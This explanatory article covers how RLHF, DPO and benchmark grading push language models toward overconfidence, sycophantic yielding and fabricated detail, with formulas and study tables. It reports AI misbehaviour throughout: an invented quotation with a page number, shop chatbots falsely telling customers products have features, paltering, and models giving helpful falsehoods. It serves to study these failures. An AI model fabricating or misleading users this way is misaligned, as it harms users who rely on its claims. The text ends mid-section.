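# How helpfulness training can push language models towards confident claims and fabricated detail under pressure

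## How assistants are trained, and what confidence and fabrication mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers turn these models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training them further to give answers people find useful. This training can also push a model to make claims more confidently than its knowledge supports, and to invent details when a user presses for more. Researchers study the problem under names including hallucination, overconfidence and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear).

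Suppose a user asks an assistant what a little-known 2009 paper on the wells of a Bronze Age village argues. Nobody has supplied the paper, and its title appeared perhaps twice in the model's training text. The model replies that, according to the paper, the village was abandoned because the water table fell, and that the evidence comes from fourteen excavated wells. When the user says this doesn't sound right, the model answers that the paper is explicit on the point and gives a supposed quotation with a page number. The quoted sentence appears nowhere in the paper. The second answer is more specific and more insistent than the first, even though the model received no new information about the wells in between.

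### From text prediction to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that came next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement in that text is labelled true or false, and that the model has to approximate the whole distribution of language from examples of fluent text. The result is a base model, which continues a question as some document might, perhaps with an answer or perhaps with more questions of the same kind.

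Everything after that is post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, and many later recipes build on this one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 to reproduce the answers they wrote to about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning.

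Next came comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine rival answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, r. For each pair of responses the reward model's training minimises

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the reward model is in effect predicting the contractor's choice with probability 0.88, and the loss is small (0.13). If it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Only differences between scores matter, so a score means nothing except "people would probably pick this one over that one".

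The last stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of the supervised version:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

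Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y given prompt x, π₀ is the same probability for the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty like this, a model can learn to produce text that the reward model scores highly but people would dislike.

The reward model's only inputs are a prompt and a response, so it can't check the response against the world. Truth therefore affects the score only to the extent that the contractors noticed it, or that the reward model learned some pattern that correlates with it. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to take truthfulness into account, and a contractor who spots a falsehood can mark it down. DeVilling (2025) therefore overstates the case in *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical argument with no experiment, by describing RLHF as a landscape in which truth carries no gradient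 at all. But contractors can't mark down falsehoods they have no means of spotting, which probably include a made-up finding about Bronze Age wells.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the model directly on the preference pairs. It keeps the form of the loss above but replaces the score r with β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), where π is the model being trained and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The model's own probabilities, measured against that copy, thus serve as the reward, and training raises the relative probability of the preferred response over the rejected one. The algorithm is simpler, but it still learns from which of two responses somebody liked better.

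A newer training stage, which *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, does not use preferences. The model attempts a task whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or an instruction with precise constraints, and earns a reward only if the check succeeds. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives the usual reward as 1 or 0. Under that scoring, a wrong answer cannot score higher than a correct one by being more appealing, but "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong guess.

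Developers run these stages in different orders. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a three-part pretraining phase followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and then reinforcement learning. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of Apertus 1.5 put reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage, while one branch of OLMo 3 applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised examples. So "post-training made the model overconfident" can refer to different procedures for different models. Where developers release a copy of the model after each stage, researchers can check which stage caused the overconfidence.

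### Helpful, honest and harmless

The goal of this training is usually stated as it was in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), which called a model aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty and is open about the limits of its knowledge. The paper added that it is not enough for a model to imitate what a humble expert would say. This matters because pretraining teaches models to imitate plausible text.

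Askell and colleagues expected the three aims to conflict at times. They also argued that, for a single user, helpfulness and honesty may not really conflict, because people value honesty and an assistant that served their interests would be honest. But preference training relies on a rater's choice between responses, which is a limited guide to a person's interests, and there the two aims can conflict. In the wells example, "I don't know that paper" is the honest reply, but it gives the user none of the information they wanted. A fluent summary looks helpful to anyone who has not read the paper, even if it is made up.

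When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, but asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. It also counts "wishy-washy" responses and needless caveats as failures. A model can meet both demands only if it has a usable internal signal of how sure it is. A rater reading the text often cannot tell whether a hedge reflects the model's actual uncertainty or is needless.

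### Accuracy, honesty and fabrication

A model's claim is accurate if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model internally treats as true, including how sure the model is. Suppose the training text consistently gave a wrong death date for a minor composer. A model that repeats the date is inaccurate but honest. If another model has no information about the composer and states a guessed year as fact, its claim is not honest, even if the year happens to be right.

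Accuracy is much easier to measure than honesty, since it needs only the output and the facts. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness because assessing honesty would require comparing the output with the model's "belief", and they had no way to read beliefs out of what they called a big black box. One can also doubt that the word "belief" applies to a model. DeVilling's answer is to judge outputs as claims, by whether the system had grounds for them, without assuming that the program has a mind. That works well for fabrication, but to call a model dishonest, one must also show that it has an internal state that tracks what is true and that its output departs from that state. Whether a given model has such a state is an empirical question.

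Fabrication means a specific detail, such as a title, quotation, date, number or finding, that the model presents as fact without any basis. OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three different dates, also wrong. The composer's death date was an ordinary error, because the model had learned a false date. The three different dissertation titles suggest that the model hadn't learned any title at all.

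A fabricated detail can be true by chance. OpenAI notes that a model guessing a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and a correct guess has no more basis than a wrong one. Most studies can count only the wrong guesses, so they will tend to undercount fabrication. The undercount will be small where lucky guesses are rare and large where they are common, as in questions with two or three possible answers.

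"Hallucination", a more common word than "fabrication", means different things in different papers. OpenAI uses it for any plausible but false statement, including a popular misconception that the model repeats. Ouyang and colleagues used it for information that a model adds when it should use only the text it was given, as in a summary. Hallucination rates from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

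### Three things called confidence

Token confidence is the probability that a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), for instance, averages it over an answer. Token confidence is easy to record when the developer exposes the probabilities, but it mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing, and averaging can hide low confidence in an important token. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a year, 0.30. The average is 0.92, which suggests near-certainty even though the model had a 70% chance of giving something other than that year.

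Stated confidence is the level of certainty expressed in a model's answer, either as a number ("about 70%") or in words ("I think, but I'm not certain"). The model generates this statement like any other text, so it may not match the token probabilities.

Confidence can also mean an assured tone, where a model writes plain declarative sentences without mentioning how certain it is. Users mostly encounter this kind. In DeVilling's example, a model's internal probability for an answer is 60%, but it replies, "Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712." Most readers will take that reply as certain.

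### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, a prediction made with confidence p should have probability p of being correct, for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test can check every value of p, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by how many answers fall in each bin:

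ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its confidence is always either 0.9 or 0.5.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.16, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The model is overconfident in the first row and underconfident in the second, but these errors do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values.

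A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The model in the table, which got 66 of 100 questions right, would have had an ECE of zero if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.66. For this reason, *The Alignment Paradox* also counts confident errors, which are wrong answers with an average token confidence of 0.95 or more. ECE also doesn't measure abstention, because a question the model declines to answer has no answer to put in a bin.

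Calibration results also depend on which measure of confidence is used. Guo and colleagues worked with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels and attach a probability to the choice. For a chatbot, a researcher can use token probabilities or stated percentages, which may give different results, and neither measures tone. DeVilling imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions at 70% confidence and gets exactly 35 right, while every reply reads "The answer is X." Its calibration is perfect, but a user who trusts every reply is wrong 30% of the time. The case is hypothetical, but it shows that researchers can't infer what users are led to believe from calibration alone.

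### Three kinds of pressure

"Pressure" here describes the user's messages and implies nothing about what a model feels. The mildest kind is a request that presupposes an answer exists. For example, "What does this paper argue?" presupposes that the model has access to the paper's contents, and any direct reply accepts that premise. In a challenge, the user disputes an answer or asks the model to justify it. In a demand for detail, the user asks for more specifics or rejects an answer as too vague. The exchange about the wells contained the first two kinds, and would have contained the third if the user had also asked for the names of the excavators.

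When a user challenges a model or demands detail, the model can escalate, adding confidence, argument or specifics with no new evidence. It can also yield, giving up its answer because the user pushed. Yielding is a form of sycophancy, and it is easy to confuse with a proper correction. DeVilling reports an exchange from October 2024 in which a user asked a commercial model the time in Tokyo, and it gave the time to the minute. The user asked if it was sure and remarked that it had no real-time access. The model apologised and withdrew the answer, which was the right response because the user had given a correct reason. If the user had asked only "Are you sure?" about a true answer, such as the capital of France, and the model had withdrawn it in the same apologetic words, it would have been yielding. Because the wording of a retraction doesn't show whether it is yielding or a proper correction,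 experimenters have to control what the user says and know in advance whether the first answer was right.

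## Why graders and raters reward an answer over an admission of ignorance

In the example of the Bronze Age wells, the model could have said that it didn't know the paper. In September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang formally set out OpenAI's explanation of why models so often guess instead. First, pretraining leaves a base model unable to tell true statements from false ones about facts that the training text rarely mentions. Second, developers judge the finished model by tests on which a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

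### How pretraining leaves errors on rare facts

The proof begins with a task that looks easier than writing, which is sorting statements into true and false. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are random errors. A language model can serve as the sorter: if it gives a statement a probability above some threshold, the statement counts as true. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, and prove that for any base model

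error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something false, and the misclassification rate is how often it classifies a statement wrongly. V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, E is the smallest number of wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. A model that has learned nothing about the person might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. Every date is then classified as false, including the right one. The model classifies all the random errors correctly and all the true statements wrongly, for a misclassification rate of 0.5. Since δ is zero here, the formula gives an error rate of at least 0.995. The actual rate is 364/365, or 0.997.

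The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all responses above the threshold and the share of real text that those responses make up. A model that always writes "I don't know" never makes an error. The bound allows this because the model puts all its probability on a response that is uncommon in real text, which makes its δ very large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the above-threshold responses too much total probability, scaling all their probabilities down would reduce the training loss, so training would not normally stop there.

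How many errors to expect depends on how many facts the training text mentions only once. This idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts some corrections:

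error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements, and s is the share that state a fact found nowhere else. With s = 0.20, E = 364 and a billion statements, the corrections come to about 0.01, so the bound is 0.19 if δ is zero. With a million statements, the bound falls to 0.08, so it is much weaker for small training sets.

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which have no pattern behind them. The title of a paper on Bronze Age wells gives some clues to its argument, so a model could guess "the water table fell" with some chance of being right, but the number of wells the archaeologists excavated is close to arbitrary.

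*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the result that did not cover questions or "I don't know" responses. That version applies only to calibrated models, which in practice means base models, so it does not show that hallucination is unavoidable, though the paper's title could suggest otherwise. A program that looked up questions in a fixed database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, and post-training could in principle move a model towards that behaviour.

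### Right-or-wrong grading

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 40% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.4 on average and abstaining scores 0, and guessing is still better if the chance is only 4%. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

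Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first abstains on those 40, so it scores 60 and says nothing false. The second guesses, so it scores about 70 and makes about 30 false statements. A leaderboard that lists only accuracy will rank the second model higher.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score responses from 1 to 10, and its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. Four of the ten use language models as graders, so a plausible wrong answer will sometimes be marked correct.

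Grading can remove the incentive to guess by charging for mistakes. Suppose the instructions state a confidence level t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with confidence p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). The guess at 40% confidence now scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, and answering pays only above 75%.

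| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Every entry in the "no penalty" column is positive, so a model graded that way has no reason to abstain at any level of confidence.

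This result concerns the best strategy for a test-taker, and the paper's main text reports no experiment in which changing the scoring changed a trained model. Whether a model learns this strategy in training depends on how the scores reach it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the effect is direct because the 1 or 0 is itself the reward. Benchmark scores have a less direct effect, by influencing which training recipes developers keep. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of false statement, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

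The argument also explains guessing better than it explains tone. A multiple-choice benchmark records only the chosen letter, so it doesn't reward a confident tone. A benchmark with written answers does reward specific ones, since "30 September" can match the answer key and "sometime in autumn" can't. The explanation for why a model would also drop its hedges has to come from how people judge whole responses.

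### What is known about human raters

The usual claim is that human raters mark down hedging and "I don't know". DeVilling asserts this in *The Polite Liar* and builds the paper's whole argument on it, but does not test it. A proper test would give raters pairs of answers with the same content, one hedged and one not, and record which they chose. The same pairs would show whether a reward model scores the unhedged answer higher.

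Ayers and colleagues (2023), in a study DeVilling cites, compared a chatbot's answers with physicians' answers to patients' questions from a public forum. Evaluators strongly preferred the chatbot's answers for quality and empathy, but nobody independently checked the answers' accuracy. Researchers can therefore record a strong preference without learning whether the preferred answers are true. The study does not show that confidence caused the preference, because the answers could differ in many other ways.

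Even raters who don't dislike hedging create this incentive if they can't tell a false specific claim from a true one, as with the made-up summary of the wells paper.

### A shop assistant trained on customer satisfaction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set up a case in which the rater can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is true. A customer asks the chatbot which of three products has a feature they need, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of the products' features, while the customer sees at most the prices. The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons between pairs of these conversations. The evaluator judged each conversation when it ended, before learning whether the product had the feature. As training went on, satisfaction rose, but customers' actual benefit from their purchases fell below zero.

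In this training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose the better conversation, in place of human raters. The experiment therefore shows what happens when developers train a model to satisfy an evaluator that can't check its claims, but not how strong the effect would be with human raters.

Most of the same researchers then studied what the trained models told customers. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. They took 1,200 shopping scenarios and varied what the chatbot's table said about the cheapest product, so that the required feature was present, absent or not specified. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent of responses before and after RLHF:

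| Feature in the chatbot's table | Claims it is present | Says it is unknown or uncertain | Claims it is absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Not specified | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

The middle row is the closest to a question that a model can't answer. The model's responses acknowledged the missing information 62% of the time before RLHF and 10% of the time afterwards. For Llama-2-7B, the rate fell from 62% to 11%. In one conversation, a customer needed a microwave oven with a quick-start button, and the table did not specify whether the cheapest oven had one. The original model's reply pointed this out, while the trained model's reply stated that all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest.

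*Machine Bullshit* also counted four forms of misleading speech. Empty rhetoric is fluent text with no substance. Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "may" or "some". Paltering means using true statements to mislead, for instance by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence, and they come closest to fabrication. After RLHF more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase, and all four forms became more common on three benchmarks:

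| Form | Marketplace (shopping) | BullshitEval (100 assistant roles) | Political Neutrality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

The paper gives these as plain percentages, which could mean relative increases or percentage points. Either way, the rises are much smaller outside the shopping setting. *RLHS* also reports a small drop on TrustLLM, a separate set of trustworthiness tests. Llama-3-8B's average hallucination score, where higher is better, fell from 0.44 to 0.43 after RLHF on customer satisfaction in shopping conversations.

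A language model, o3-mini, did the counting from written definitions. To check it, the researchers asked 1,200 people to label a sample of responses. The people hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's labels matched the majority's in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed. The results on product features are stronger evidence than these counts, because there the researchers knew what the chatbot's table contained and needed a judge only to classify the chatbot's claims.

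The increase in weasel words also suggests that RLHF doesn't always make models sound more certain. When the table didn't specify whether any of three televisions had HDR, a display feature, the trained model said that two were "likely" to have it. The hedge still encourages the customer to buy, and it hides that the model had no information either way.

### Training a model to be warmer

A model's accuracy can also fall when nobody rewards it for giving answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then used supervised fine-tuning, with no rater or reward model, to train Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

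The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The warmer versions did worse on all four tasks:

| Task | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

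Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but after adjusting for length the researchers still found a 7-point increase in the error rate. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

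The cold-style control is good evidence that the warmth caused the errors. However, the experiment measured wrong answers, not confidence or willingness to say "I don't know". It shows that training a model's manner can change what it says about facts, which is a reason to doubt that developers can train for pleasantness without affecting accuracy.

### Evidence that RLHF improves honesty

In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect of RLHF. They asked models to play a guide who helps tourists choose mushrooms. Each colour and pattern has a value, and a mushroom's tastiness is the sum of the two, so a red (0) spotted (+1) mushroom scores +1. Only the guide knows these values. The guide can make one statement, such as "Spots are +1", and the tourist then picks one of three mushrooms.

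A statement is truthful if it gives the feature's real value, and helpful if it leads the tourist to choose a better mushroom on average. A statement can be one without being the other. If spots are worth +1, then "Spots are +2" is false but still steers the tourist towards a good mushroom, while "Red is 0" might be true but not help the tourist choose.

The researchers tested seven models, including two base models and their chat versions. They asked the models for a statement either directly or after written reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives the percentage of statements that were truthful and helpful.

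| Model | Truthful, direct | Helpful, direct | Truthful, with reasoning | Helpful, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 41 | 51 | 56 | 87 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 59 | 74 | 57 | 94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (base) | 63 | 61 | 55 | 60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 91 | 72 | 57 | 83 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 66 | 96 | 73 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 89 | 100 | 90 |

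When answering directly, both chat models were more truthful than their base models, by 18 and 28 points, and also more helpful. When the models reasoned first, the gain in truthfulness almost disappeared. Llama's chat model scored 57% against its base model's 56%, and Mixtral's scored 57% against 55%. Reasoning first lowered Mixtral Instruct's truthfulness by 34 points and raised its helpfulness by 11. Of its false statements, 81% were helpful.

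Liu and colleagues also estimated how each model weighed the two values, using the formula

utility = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

where λ = 0 means that only truth counts and λ = 1 means that only the tourist's choice counts. Reasoning raised λ from 0.68 to 0.90 in Llama 2 Chat and from 0.50 to 0.85 in Mixtral Instruct. There was very strong evidence of such a shift in four of the seven models, but GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo barely moved. *Machine Bullshit* found something similar with a different method: asking models to reason first increased empty rhetoric and paltering, by 20.9% and 11.5% in GPT-4o-mini.

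In a second experiment, the guide could only make a given statement or stay silent, and each statement was either true but unhelpful or false but helpful. λ was 1.00 for the base version of Mixtral and 0.08 for the Instruct version, so here RLHF moved the model strongly towards honesty. Llama 2 Chat, without reasoning, stayed silent every time, so the experiment couldn't measure how it trades honesty against helpfulness.

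These results have limits. The researchers discarded responses that did not fit the required format, leaving between 53% and 97% of the Llama and Mixtral responses in the first experiment usable, depending on the model and prompt. Developers also usually apply supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, so RLHF is not the only difference between a chat version and its base model. All seven models date from 2023, and the effect of a prompt on them may not carry over to today's reasoning models, which learn to reason during training.

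Still, Liu and colleagues' results show that RLHF does not always make models less truthful. They are also compatible with the shopping results. The mushroom guide had every relevant fact in its prompt, so the experiment tests whether a model will say something it has been told is false, not whether it will admit ignorance. The shopping models learned only from a simulated customer's satisfaction, whereas a developer training a general assistant can tell raters to consider truthfulness, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Preference training can probably make a model more or less truthful, depending on what the evaluators can check and what they are told to reward.

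### Whether helpfulness and honesty really conflict

The shopping results are compatible with Askell and colleagues' view that the two aims may not conflict for a single user. A customer who buys a microwave without the button they needed has not been helped, however satisfied they felt at the time. On this view, the aims appear to conflict because developers measure helpfulness badly.

Liang and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* with 200 human participants. They trained one version of Llama-3-8B on ratings from the end of each conversation, as before. They trained another on ratings that the simulated customer gave after a simulated outcome, such as discovering that the television did not have 8K resolution. Each participant talked to one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second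 rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people rated the model trained on the better measure almost as highly as the other version, which misled them much more often. Once they knew the outcome, they clearly preferred the honest model. The objection is right in this setting because customers who rate at the end of a conversation rely on beliefs about the product that the chatbot has just shaped, while those who rate after the outcome can judge the product itself.

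But a better measure needs an outcome that the evaluator can observe or simulate. A shopper finds out about the microwave when it arrives, while someone who reads an invented summary of a paper about wells may discover the error only months later, when a colleague looks for the quotation, if ever. For questions like the one about wells, developers may have little to judge except how the answer looks, even if they agree that a fabricated answer is not helpful.

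The mushroom experiment shows that honesty and helpfulness can conflict even when helpfulness is measured perfectly, since the false claim "Spots are +2" helps the tourist. This doesn't justify fabrication, however. The guide can choose a useful falsehood only because it knows which mushrooms are good. A model that doesn't know what a paper argues can't tell which invention would lead the reader to the right conclusion.

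A guess can sometimes help the user. By the scoring rule above, a guess with probability p of being right is worth making if a wrong answer does less than p/(1 − p) times as much harm as a right answer does good. At 40% confidence this ratio is two-thirds, so the guess may be worthwhile if the user can check it easily, and more so if the model labels it as a guess. For a birthday guessed at random, the ratio is 1/364. For an invented quotation with a page number it is smaller still, and a wrong quotation would rarely do so little harm.

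## What post-training does to a model's confidence

Guessing would do less harm if a model's probabilities still showed which answers were guesses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign that post-training can weaken this signal. On multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability the model gives to the option it picks, the base model was well calibrated but became less so after post-training.

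GPT-4 does not seem to have lost knowledge during post-training. OpenAI found that the base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in its exams, and that post-training improved results on tests of factuality. A model can therefore become more accurate while its probabilities become a worse guide to which of its answers are right. OpenAI said it had used RLHF but withheld further details of the training, so outside researchers couldn't trace the change in the probabilities to a particular step.

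*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared four methods on open models using four-option questions, and direct preference optimization (DPO) had the worst calibration. But the other methods included the paper's own correction, so this ranking is weaker evidence about DPO than a comparison with the base model would be.

### Near-certain errors in five pairs of models

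*The Alignment Paradox*, a preprint from September 2026, makes that comparison for five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each base model has an instruction-tuned counterpart, the version its developer post-trained as an assistant. The researchers asked both versions 22,267 short factual questions. Of these, 9,758 came from the trivia set TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, which was generated from a database of facts about named people, places and works.

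The researchers measured token confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which a single low-probability token lowers more than it lowers an ordinary average. The ten-token answer with one token at 0.30 and nine at 0.99 has an ordinary average of 0.92 but a geometric mean of 0.88. The researchers then counted wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more. The table gives each figure for the base model and then for the tuned one. The fourth column is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

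| Model | Near-certain errors | Increase | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong | ECE | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1× | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 52.3% → 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4× | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 45.9% → 37.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 15.7× | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 55.3% → 45.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10.0× | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 57.7% → 47.6% |
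| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8× | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 51.0% → 43.4% |

A calibrated model should get at most 5% of its answers wrong at this level of confidence. All five base models met that standard, but none of the tuned models did. Near-certain errors increased 10 to 35 times because the tuned models gave two to four times as many near-certain answers, and those answers were three to ten times as likely to be wrong. Even so, near-certain errors made up only about 5% to 16% of the tuned models' errors.

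Some of the errors are about well-known facts. One tuned model named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a confidence of 0.992, and another gave Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan with a confidence of 0.987. Two annotators checked 500 near-certain errors and confirmed 493 of them, so faulty marking doesn't explain the result.

Most of the increase, though, came from less familiar names. PopQA records monthly Wikipedia page views for each subject, and near-certain errors were most frequent for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 views. The tuned Mistral-7B made near-certain errors on 9.4% of PopQA questions and 4.6% of TriviaQA questions. When it made one on PopQA, where the questions are more obscure, the right answer was rarely a close second. The first token of the right answer typically ranked 42nd among the model's candidates, compared with 6th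 for near-certain errors on TriviaQA.

The errors also tend to recur. The researchers sampled ten new answers to questions that had produced near-certain errors, using a common setting that adds some randomness. The same false name came back for 68.4% of Mistral-7B's errors and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's. Some recurrence is expected, because an answer whose tokens all have high probability will usually come out the same way again. But recurrence makes fabrication harder to detect by comparing repeated answers. OpenAI's researchers could recognise invented dissertation titles because the chatbot gave a different one each time. A similar check, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one 78% of the time for base models and 51% of the time for tuned ones, where 50% is chance.

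### Prompts, missing abstentions and conflicting figures

A tuned model normally receives its question inside a chat template, the markup that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. The template itself might make a model answer more assertively, so the researchers also tested three tuned models without it. These are the numbers of near-certain errors:

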